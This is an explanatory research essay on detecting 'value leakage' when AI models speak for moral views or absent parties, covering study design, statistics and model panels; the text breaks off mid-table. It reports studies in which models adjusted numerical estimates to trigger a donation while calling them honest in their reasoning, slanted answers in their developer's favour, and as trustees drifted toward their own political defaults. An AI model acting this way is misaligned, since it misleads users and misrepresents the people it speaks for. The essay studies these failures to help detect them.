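# Comparing AI models from different developers to detect value leakage

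## Background: AI systems that speak for others, and how a developer's values can enter

Users can ask a language model to speak for someone or something else, such as a voter, a shareholder, a moral theory, a river, or people who will be born in two hundred years. The answer may fairly represent that party's views or needs, but it may also carry values from the model's training that the party does not share. One way to look for such values is to give the same task to a panel of models from different developers, countries and training methods, and compare their answers.

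### Why an AI system might represent a moral view or an absent party

The idea of appointing delegates for moral views is older than the AI models that could now act as those delegates. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose that a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct should act as an imagined parliament would decide. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be correct, and the delegates bargain and trade votes before voting. Newberry and Ord lean towards a rule called proportional chances voting, under which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so a majority cannot simply override everyone else. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a version in which an AI system simulates the parliament to decide how to act, with perhaps 40% of the delegates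 representing utilitarianism and 30% each representing Kantianism and virtue ethics.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-term future is likely to be, gives a reason to want such delegates on a much larger scale. Two people with different values can often both gain from a deal. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world is better. Very capable AI delegates could spend far more time than people do searching for such deals. The essay also observes that groups who suffered discrimination won much of their progress by advocating for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes, which chickens and people who do not exist yet cannot do.

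*Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) makes a similar case for businesses, local communities and international bodies. It separates the right to voice from the right to decide. An AI system might advise a planning board on how urban expansion would affect local ecosystems without having a vote, or it might be a voting member of a wildlife board. *Citiverse* (Autero, de Jonge and Varissaari) describes one early project, in which the Finnish city of Tampere is exploring an AI agent with a house sparrow avatar as a participant in urban planning.

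A slanted advocate would distort the resulting compromise, as Newberry and Ord's example shows. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare (which favours the pie), 30% in one that also counts vertebrates but not clams (linguine), 10% in one that counts all animals (curry), and 20% in one that forbids only pork. Suppose the delegates of this last theory split their votes evenly between the two dishes it allows. The pie and the linguine then each have a 40% chance of winning, and the curry has 20%. Now suppose an AI model plays the delegates for the vertebrate theory, and its training has given it a concern for clams that the theory lacks. Those delegates vote for curry, raising its chance to 50%, although Kira gives only 10% credence to the idea that clams matter. Bargaining can make the distortion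 worse, because a delegate who overstates a theory's concern for clams will give up things the theory does value to protect clams.

How much this matters in practice depends on how much the AI influences people. ITI's *Can AI Speak for Nature?*, a research institute's summary of its own experiment, describes how participants chose a site for a new university campus with advice from one of two AI assistants. One spoke from the perspective of the Tagus Estuary in Portugal, and the other put human interests first. The estuary's assistant changed the reasons participants gave for their final choices but did not significantly change the choices themselves.

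An advocate may also be too strong or too weak. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents represent simulated people in 5,947 discussions about how to divide a budget among four priorities. They assigned the underlying models at random and measured how closely each group's final budget matched the one each simulated person had wanted. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 got closer matches than agents built on any of the other four models, and agents built on Mistral Large got worse ones. The American model GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not differ significantly from one another. The choice of model can therefore shift a negotiated result even if every agent describes its client's wishes accurately.

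### Three views and one question

Suppose a panel of models speaks for three moral views. The utilitarian view judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce. The Kantian view requires people to act on rules that everyone could follow and to treat persons as ends in themselves. The Confucian view centres on cultivating virtue within human relationships, with care that starts in the family and extends outward. Each model rates from 0 to 100 how much weight each view gives to reducing the suffering of wild animals from causes such as hunger, disease and predators.

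A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a model whose view to express. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, contains one for a strict Kantian. It sets out the universal-law test and the ban on using people merely as means, and ends with "Duty, not outcome, decides what is right." It doesn't mention animals. Kant himself thought that humans have duties regarding animals but owe those duties to themselves and other humans. Confucian classics praise compassion towards animals and rank it below the care due to people. Utilitarians count any suffering but disagree about whether interfering in nature would reduce it. None of the three traditions gives a number, so the model has to supply one, and that number can come from its training.

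The represented view is the moral view or absent party the model has to speak for. Value leakage occurs when values from the model's training enter its account of a represented view that does not contain them. For example, a model speaking for a Kantian might give wild animals great weight only because its developer's training rewarded concern for animals. A developer imprint is the part of a model's output that comes from one developer's choices and changes when another developer's model does the task. An imprint may be harmless, such as a habit of giving round numbers. Leakage can also occur without an imprint when every developer's training raises the weight a Kantian is said to give wild animals by the same amount. The models then share a bias that comparing them will not reveal. Detecting it requires an outside reference, such as a survey of Kantian philosophers.

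*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any case in which a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes. Its experiments use ordinary questions rather than tasks where the model speaks for someone else, but they show that the effect can be large and hard to see. In one experiment, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate falls on a particular side of a threshold. On a scale where 0 means that the threshold has no effect on the estimate and 1 means that the estimate always falls on the side that triggers the donation, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. The Claude models often stated in their reasoning that the estimate was honest while adjusting it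 until it crossed the threshold.

Another of their tests bears more directly on a developer's influence. A user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their own developer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. A developer's influence on a model therefore need not favour the developer. Betley and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these scores, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude, and partly because a low score may mean that a model has weak preferences about the outcome rather than that it keeps strong ones out of its answers.

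### Where values can enter

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer gathers a very large amount of text and trains the model to predict it piece by piece. The developer must decide which books and websites to include, how much text to use in each language, and which pages to filter out as offensive or worthless. These choices can affect the values a model expresses. For example, much of the writing on wild animal suffering is recent, in English, and by authors with utilitarian sympathies. A model that learned about the subject mainly from these authors may reproduce their concerns even when prompted to speak as a Confucian. Including more classical Chinese commentary might change how the model portrays a Confucian. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

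Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a manner and limits chosen by the developer. Developers commonly pay human raters to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to give the kind of answer raters prefer. If raters prefer answers that sound compassionate, some of that compassion may turn up in personas that should lack it. Developers also write down principles and train models to follow them. Betley and colleagues note that Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers both how Claude should pursue moral values and how it should relate to Anthropic. Some developers also use distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. A model can therefore pick up values from a company that had no direct part in building it, so its values can depend on its lineage, meaning the base model, data and other models' outputs used to make it.

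Refusal rules are also part of post-training, but they cause missing answers, while the other influences slant the answers a model gives. Anthis and colleagues started 6,000 discussions and lost only 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. But if one developer's models refused to speak for the Kantian far more often than other developers' models did, their remaining answers would no longer be a fair sample of what they produce.

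After training, the company running a chat service can still influence the model's answers through a system prompt, a text placed before the user's first message and usually hidden from the user. The company may use it to tell the model to stay neutral on disputed moral questions, which could pull all three views towards the middle of the scale. The company can rewrite the prompt without retraining the model, and the prompt is often absent when researchers reach the same model through a programming interface. Betley and colleagues found that adding the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, often greatly reduced value leakage in the giraffe test and similar tests. A researcher who tests the model without its system prompt may therefore measure more or less leakage than the public encounters.

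Legal requirements affect a model through the other stages. China's rules on AI-generated content, for example, require developers to keep certain content out of their products. To do this, a developer can filter the pretraining text, train the model to refuse, or add a line to the system prompt. Such rules are unlikely to mention wild animals, but they could well affect how a model presents Confucian thought.

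### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long distinguished two ways of representing someone. A delegate repeats that person's views, while a trustee judges what would serve the person and may depart from what they say they want. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them.

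A trustee has more freedom than a delegate to act on its own values, and *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how four American models used that freedom. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional US voters (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). The voters faced ten contested policies, such as more immigration or a higher minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination requirements for schools. Each policy was phrased in two opposite ways. The researchers first recorded each model's default answer by asking it, with no voter in the prompt, whether it would support the policy as beneficial to society.

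In the delegate condition the model read a biography and predicted the person's vote. In the trustee condition it never chose a vote directly. It scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One version asked for scores u₀ to u₅ for six successive five-year periods and added them up as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅,

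where α lies between 0 and 1. An α near 1 counts the distant future almost as much as the present, and a small α nearly ignores it. The trustee votes yes if U is higher for passing than for failing. A second version asked for just two scores, short-term and long-term, and took a weighted average.

In all four models, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's default on the contested policies. The table shows the percentage of votes that matched that default.

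| | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 73 |
| Republican voters, all models | 19 | 62 |
| Independent voters, all models | 78 | 81 |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92 | 86 |

The defaults leaned liberal, so Republican voters, who started furthest from them, moved most. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average. Trusteeship also had a benefit. On the policies with expert consensus, votes generally moved towards the experts' position, and support for limits on carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

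Voters' financial interests may explain part of the shift, since several of the contested policies provide benefits and trustees are prompted to judge what is good for the individual voter. One fictional Republican, Margaret Thompson, is in poor health and supports a family. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a universal pension. As her trustee, it gave her a long-term score of 90 with the pension and 40 without it, which looks like a reasonable estimate of her finances and need not reflect the model's politics. The jump on immigration is harder to explain this way. Because the voters are fictional, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted their positions correctly or whether the trustees served them well.

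All four models gave the same default on 16 of the 20 contested statements, so a comparison of Anthropic's models with OpenAI's would find no difference on most of the positions towards which the trustees drifted. Only one statement divided the models cleanly by company. Both GPT models supported allowing race and gender as factors in hiring and admissions, and both Claude models opposed it. But when the statement was reversed to say that only merit should count, GPT-4o mini supported it and the other three models rejected it, so the split is not clear evidence of a developer's influence.

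In the three-view example, an AI asked how much weight Kantians give to wild animals is being asked to act as a delegate. If it is asked what a Kantian ought to conclude after long reflection, it has to act as a trustee, and we should expect more leakage. An AI that speaks for the animals themselves, or for future people, is a trustee whatever its prompt says, because they cannot authorise it or hold it to account. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) treats those powers as fundamental to representation, and proposes that shareholders receive an explanation of each vote their AI casts and correct it where it misreads them. When those represented can do none of this, the AI's designers have a large influence on what it says. *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (2026) reports from discussions of design prototypes that once non-human interests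 are given a voice or a body, how they come across depends heavily on design choices.

### Habermolt, a deployed system

People who can correct their AI representative may not do so. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public web platform where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file called the memory. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals set by the user, joins those for which it judges the memory sufficient, and writes an opinion in the user's name. Agents can also propose a joint statement. Every agent ranks the proposals, and the platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. By May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

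Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within a deliberation were in content, with higher scores meaning more similar. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745. Those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of them. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same words. This is what one would expect if the model falls back on its own tendencies when the memory doesn't cover the topic, as it might when speaking for a Kantian about wild animals. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive.

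Some users brought agents hosted elsewhere, which presumably ran on a wider range of models. These agents' opinions were just as alike, at 0.747. If the similarity came from one developer's model, their opinions should have varied more. Low and colleagues conclude that the similarity is probably a general property of language models on such topics.

Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform, 8 had ever revised one. Even a correction that reaches the agent's memory changes only what the agent writes later. Opinions already submitted stay the same unless the user finds and fixes each one.

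## What agreement and disagreement between models can show

### The four parts of an answer

Suppose a researcher asks two models from different developers, A and B, how much weight the Kantian view gives to reducing wild animal suffering. Model A's answer is the sum of four parts:

Y_A = V + S + D_A + e_A

V is the view's content, here the number that an accurate account of Kantianism would give. S is the shared bias, the amount by which every model in the panel misses that number in the same direction. D_A is A's developer imprint. The noise, e_A, is whatever changes when A answers the same question again. Model B's answer has the same form, with its own imprint and noise. Subtracting one from the other gives

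Y_A − Y_B = (D_A − D_B) + (e_A − e_B).

Averaging over many runs shrinks the noise, which leaves the difference between the two imprints. V and S cancel because both answers contain them. A comparison can therefore reveal an imprint but not a shared bias. It also can't show which model is faithful. If A answers 40 points higher than B, A may be 40 too high, B may be 40 too low, or A may be 20 too high and B 20 too low.

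Chemists have the same problem when they check measurements. A laboratory that repeats its own measurement sees only random scatter, because a badly calibrated instrument shifts every repeat by the same amount. If several laboratories measure the same sample, their biases appear as scatter between laboratories. According to guidance from IUPAC, the international chemistry union, this scatter measures the total inaccuracy only if the average across laboratories is free of bias. Thompson (2000), in *Towards a unified model of errors in analytical measurement*, arranges the errors as a ladder, from the bias of the method through the bias of the laboratory and of the run to the variation between repeats. Laboratories that all use one method share its bias, as models share S. Thompson warns that the errors high on the ladder are usually about as large as the accessible ones, and that chemists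 are likely to overlook them.

Whether a bias appears to be shared or one developer's imprint depends on which models are compared. Suppose four models estimate that Kantians would give wild animals a weight of 60, a fifth estimates 20, and 20 is accurate. Comparing only the first four would not reveal their error of 40. If the fifth is included, the researcher sees a difference but may blame the fifth model because it differs from the rest, even though its developer avoided the others' mistake.

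### Four cases

The table applies the sum to the three views. The numbers are invented, and it assumes that averaging has removed the noise.

| Case | View | Accurate answer | Shared bias | A's imprint | B's imprint | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both faithful | Utilitarian | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Both biased alike | Kantian | 20 | +40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Imprint | Kantian | 20 | 0 | +40 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
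| Open question | Confucian | anything from 20 to 60 | – | – | – | 60 | 20 |

The researcher sees only the last two columns, and so cannot distinguish faithful agreement from shared bias, or an imprint from an open question.

The largely utilitarian writing on wild animals could produce both kinds of agreement. It would help two models describe the utilitarian view accurately, and it could lead both to overstate the Kantian weight. No measure of agreement can detect an error that all the models share, and adding a third or a tenth model with the same bias would only produce more answers of 60. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which studies agreement between models on reasoning problems, calls the probability that all models agree on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor".

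In the imprint row, A's developer may have rewarded concern for animals during post-training, in which case the extra 40 points would be value leakage. But A may also know less about Kant. *MoReBench* (2025) scored how well models reason within a given moral framework. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% on contractarianism, which treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people. Scores also varied widely between models on the last two. If a panel disagrees about a virtue-centred view such as Confucianism, some of the disagreement may come from differences in skill.

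### What agreement is worth

Agreement still counts as evidence of fidelity, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Consider two hypotheses, that both models describe the Kantian view faithfully and that neither does, leaving aside the possibility that only one does. Count answers as agreeing if they lie within 10 points of each other. Faithful models should agree nearly always, say 90% of the time, with noise accounting for the rest. A researcher who starts with even odds and then sees the models agree should put the probability that they are faithful at

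P(faithful | agree) = 0.9 / (0.9 + u),

where u is the chance that two unfaithful models agree. If u is 0.30, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If u is 0.75, it rises only to about 0.55, so the agreement has told the researcher almost nothing.

The value of u depends on whether unfaithful models make the same mistake. If each picked a number at random between 0 and 100, two of them would land within 10 points of each other 19% of the time. They would agree more often if some settled on 60, because the writing they all learned from suggests it, and the rest still picked at random. The chance of agreement reaches 30% if 36% of the unfaithful models settle on 60, and 75% if 83% do. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves more generally that agreement can be both high and wrong only when errors concentrate on a single wrong answer. Errors did concentrate in *Do Large Language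 Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Disagreement lowers the probability that both models are faithful more than agreement raises it. Faithful models disagree only 10% of the time in this example, so a disagreement lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.125 if u is 0.30, and to about 0.29 if u is 0.75. These figures assume that the question has one right answer. If the view leaves the question open, faithful models may disagree half the time, and a disagreement lowers the probability only to about 0.42 if u is 0.30.

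Philosophers of climate science have debated whether larger panels of models help, since climate models share many simplifications. Many agree with Wendy Parker that agreement among today's models shouldn't significantly raise scientists' confidence in an interesting hypothesis about the future climate. In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier replies that evidence can accumulate even when models are far from independent. In Dethier's example, ten models all support a hypothesis. Each is 1.5 times as likely to support it if it is true as if it is false. If the models were independent, their agreement would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Dethier then assumes that the models' clustering is explained five times better if the hypothesis is false than if it is true, and divides by five. The odds still rise about twelvefold, which raises a researcher's probability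 for the hypothesis from 0.5 to above 0.9.

The conclusion depends on the size of that last correction. Ten copies of one model would multiply the odds by only 1.5, for a probability of 0.6, because the other nine answers add nothing to the first. Dethier argues that climate models are not this bad, since scientists have checked them against observations and would probably have noticed if they tended to agree on falsehoods. A panel of models that agrees on a moral view will rarely have a comparable record.

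Dethier also shows that agreement cannot distinguish between overlapping hypotheses. If every model gives a Kantian weight between 50 and 70, the models agree that the weight lies in that range, but also that it lies between 40 and 80. A researcher will learn more from agreement on a question with mutually exclusive answers, such as whether the weight is above or below 50.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

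Psychologists were working on a similar problem long before language models existed. A person's score on a personality test reflects the trait the test is supposed to measure, but also the method, since some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. They looked for four things:

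- Measures of one trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
- These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
- They should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

Psychological tests often failed. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected classmates' general opinion of a child more than either trait.

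To apply the matrix here, let views take the place of traits and models the place of methods. Questions take the place of the people tested. Suppose A and B each answer 40 moral questions as a Kantian and again as a Confucian, and the researcher correlates the lists of answers. The results might look like this:

| Lists of answers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A's Kantian and B's Kantian | 0.60 |
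| A's Confucian and B's Confucian | 0.55 |
| A's Kantian and A's Confucian | 0.80 |
| B's Kantian and B's Confucian | 0.40 |
| A's Kantian and B's Confucian | 0.35 |
| A's Confucian and B's Kantian | 0.35 |

Model A's and model B's Kantian answers resemble each other more than either resembles the other model's Confucian answers, so the prompts have some effect. But A's Kantian answers are closer to its own Confucian answers than to B's Kantian ones, which suggests that A adds something of its own to both roles. A comparison on a single question could not have singled out A. This is not proof, because B may be exaggerating the contrast between the two traditions.

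Campbell and Fiske discuss a closer parallel, a study of ratings in which each rater can count as a separate method. The ratings generally failed the third requirement, because two raters' scores for the same trait did not correlate more highly than one rater's scores for different traits. In AI research, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the matrix to 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks meant to measure the same ability rank models similarly. That study treats models as the subjects being tested, while a comparison for value leakage uses them as the measuring instruments.

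The analogy fails in several places. Correlations don't depend on the overall level of the answers. If A added 20 points to every answer it gave as a Kantian, every number in the table would stay the same. The matrix therefore has to be read alongside a direct comparison of the answers.

Campbell and Fiske also wanted methods with nothing in common, but AI models are trained on much of the same text. They recognised that methods often overlap and that this raises all the correlations between them, including those meant to show validity, so they recommended checking how far the same-trait correlations exceed the rest. This works for a shared bias that affects all views equally, such as a general sympathy for animals, because it would raise the 0.35s along with the 0.60. But if every model misrepresents Kant in the same way and represents Confucius correctly, only the 0.60 rises, and the shared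 error looks just like accurate representation.

Moral views also overlap. Kantians and Confucians condemn many of the same acts, so a model's answers for the two views should correlate somewhat even if it describes both perfectly. Campbell and Fiske describe tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge in which a general factor accounted for an estimated 61% of the systematic variation. The factor could have reflected real ability common to both subjects, or the multiple-choice format and answer sheets that all the tests used. They thought it could not be interpreted without adding methods and traits that differed more. For a panel of models, this would mean adding models that share less training and asking about moral views that are known to conflict.

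### When the view leaves the question open

When two methods of measuring a trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The third explanation often deserves attention when the trait is a moral view. For example, the Confucian classics don't settle how much weight to give a wild animal's suffering. One Confucian might stress the priority of the family and say 20, while another might stress the outward growth of compassion and say 60. V is then a range, and there is no fact about how far an answer of 60 departs from it. Models A and B could both be giving reasonable readings. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses disagreement between models as a warning sign but acknowledges that the sign is unreliable when a question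 has several distinct correct answers.

However, a model's own values can enter most easily when a question is open. If A says 60 because its training rewarded concern for animals, this is value leakage, even though no Confucian text rules out 60. A faithful delegate would say that the tradition doesn't settle the matter. So the last two rows of the table of cases can both apply to the same disagreement, because the openness of the view allows models to differ, and their developers' choices may determine which way each one goes.

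*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) has an example that seems to involve both. Three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the document, not to mistakes. But Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter than the other two models, flagging 48.1% of the responses as problematic, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ambiguity lets a model be strict or lenient, but it doesn't explain why Claude was the strictest.

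Models tend to fill gaps unless told not to. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models three-part questions on subjects such as visas and university admission, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. An added instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something cut these rates to 0% and 6%. This was a small pilot about facts, but it suggests that researchers should explicitly allow a model to answer that the view does not settle the question.

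The instruction would be harder to apply to a moral view. A model restricted to the strict Kantian's persona prompt couldn't say anything about animals, while a model free to use everything it knows about Kant could also bring in other things. Mohammadi also found that models given the instruction still overstated the material, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into "no". With a stricter judge model, about 17% of Claude's answers on covered parts and 19% of Llama's contained an added claim. A model could similarly turn "Confucians rank animals below people" into "Confucians give wild animals no weight".

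Without such an instruction, models rarely point out that a question is open. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but hardly ever ask for clarification when answering one. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so for no more than about 5% of ambiguous questions.

A researcher might try to find open questions by running each model many times and checking whether its answers vary. They varied in *DRIP-R* (2026), which had models make decisions under ambiguous retail policies. Across three runs, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself 69.5% of the time and GPT-5 only 34.2%. Different OpenAI models agreed with each other 21.1% of the time, and all four models in the study reached the same decision in only 4.2% of cases. *DRIP-R* concludes that the ambiguity caused the disagreement, rather than differences between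 developers. The results support the claim about ambiguity better than the claim about developers, since three of the four models came from OpenAI.

Scatter across runs can reveal an open question, but a model may also answer an open question the same way every time. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B programming tasks with deliberately vague descriptions. One task, ambiguous even in its original wording, asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude repeatedly returned the largest number of any kind, while the tests required the largest whole number. The researchers ran each model ten times on the vague versions of one set of short tasks. All ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks, and on 23% to 55% of the tasks all ten followed the same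 wrong interpretation. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports similar behaviour on ambiguous questions in ordinary language, where models pick an arbitrary reading and answer with apparent confidence. Model A could therefore say 60 on every run and model B 20, even though Confucianism allows both.

Asking each model the question without assigning it a view can help show where its number came from. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) makes a similar comparison for simulated people, between the answers a model gives with a full description of a person, with only demographic details, and with an empty persona. Suppose A gives wild animals a weight of 65 by default and 60 when answering as a Confucian, while B gives 25 and 20. The difference between the two Confucian answers then matches the difference between the defaults, which suggests that each model has filled gaps in the Confucian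 view with its own values. If both defaults were 65, they could not explain B's Confucian answer of 20, and the researcher would have to look for a difference in how the models understand Confucianism. But if both models gave 65 by default and 60 as a Confucian, the match would be much harder to interpret. They might share a bias, or they might have been trained on values that happen to be close to one reading of the tradition.

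## Choosing the models, the prompts and the answers to compare

### The panel

If a researcher compares one American model with one Chinese model and their Kantian answers differ, the cause could be the developer, the country of origin, or a difference in size, age or training method. A better panel includes several developers from each country and at least two models from each developer. If one developer's models lean the same way and other models from that country don't, the developer is a more likely source than the country. Where a developer has released both the base and post-trained versions of a model, including both shows what post-training changed.

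*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) studies how models grade medical answers, using two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. This selection suits the paper's question, which is about developers, but it would not work for a question about countries. Qwen is the only Chinese family, and its two models ranked last of the eight on quality, so anything that set them apart could come from Alibaba, from China or from lower ability.

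Brand names are a poor guide to which models are related. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor made it by continuing the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The launch materials did not name Kimi, which a co-founder later called "a miss", as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports. Anyone who included both in a panel, counting Composer 2 as American and Kimi as Chinese, would be comparing two closely related models, and any values that both took from Kimi's original training would not show up as a difference between them.

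When developers don't disclose which model another was derived from, researchers can sometimes test for it. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, compare the decisions that two models make on selected prompts, so they don't need access to the models' internals. On 770 pairs of models, their method identified 88% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their test separates descendants from independent models, but it classes distilled models as independent. That is correct for ancestry but unhelpful for studying value leakage, since distillation can also pass on values. Other methods, which *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reviews, build a family tree from how similar the models' outputs are. Using these methods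 in a study of values risks circularity, because unrelated models with a shared bias also produce similar outputs.

The researcher also has to use one fixed version of each model. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, notes that deployed models can change between versions without announcement. A dated name such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 identifies one version, but the company can move an undated name such as deepseek-chat to a newer model at any time. For models with undated names, it helps to finish all the runs within a few days and record the dates, the system prompt and the sampling settings.

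### Every model, every view, every language

Each model should answer for each view in each prompt language. If the Chinese models answered for the Confucian view in Chinese and the American models in English, nobody could separate the effect of the model from that of the language. Eight models, three views plus a version with no assigned view, and two languages give 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 combinations. The translations also need checking. Libovický (2026) used the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* and had native speakers correct machine translations against the survey's official ones.

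Repeating each cell measures how much a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model's answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two models' averages over n runs then has a standard error of 10 × √(2/n), which is 4.5 points for 10 runs and 2.6 for 30. A true difference of 6 points would be hard to distinguish from noise with 10 runs and fairly clear with 30. Thirty runs in each of the 64 cells would produce 1,920 answers to a single question.

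Some researchers avoid noise by making the model choose the most probable next word every time, which is called greedy decoding. This gives stable answers, but they can be unlike the model's typical ones. Libovický compared one Mistral model's survey answers with those of Americans, using the mean squared difference. When the model reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers many times, the difference was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. With greedy decoding and the same prompt, it was 0.188, more than twice the difference between Germany and Iran. Libovický recommends taking dozens of samples.

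### Survey items or open descriptions

Answers to questions with fixed options are easy to compare, but the options can shape the result. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put the same questions to three small models as multiple choice, as statements to rate and as open questions. Changing the format sometimes reversed the models' ranking. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing because maths is too hard. When asked who is bad at maths, only Mistral picked the boy from a list of options, while only Gemma named him in free text.

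Researchers disagree about how fixed options affect the answers. *GYROval* (2026) summarises one study in which choices became more random after correction for option order, another in which cultural differences grew once the options were removed, and a third that found the formats fairly consistent. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues that open questions are most useful when researchers don't know the full range of possible answers. This is often the case with moral views. An open question lets a Confucian persona explain that the tradition ranks duties without assigning weights. Researchers can also combine the formats, as Buyl and colleagues do by asking for a free description and then a rating of that description.

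### Answering as a person or predicting one

A prompt can ask a model to be a Kantian or to predict what a Kantian would say. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether such differences matter, using countries instead of moral views. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 combinations of language and country. The first framing only put the question in the local language. The other three added a sentence about the country. For each answer they calculated

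alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H),

where H is the distribution of answers from that country's survey respondents, B is the model's answer to the plain question in English, R is its answer under the framing, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. A positive value means that the framing moved the model closer to the country's people. The table gives the averages, with the prompts in English and Egypt as the example.

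| Framing | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Egypt." | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Egypt." | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

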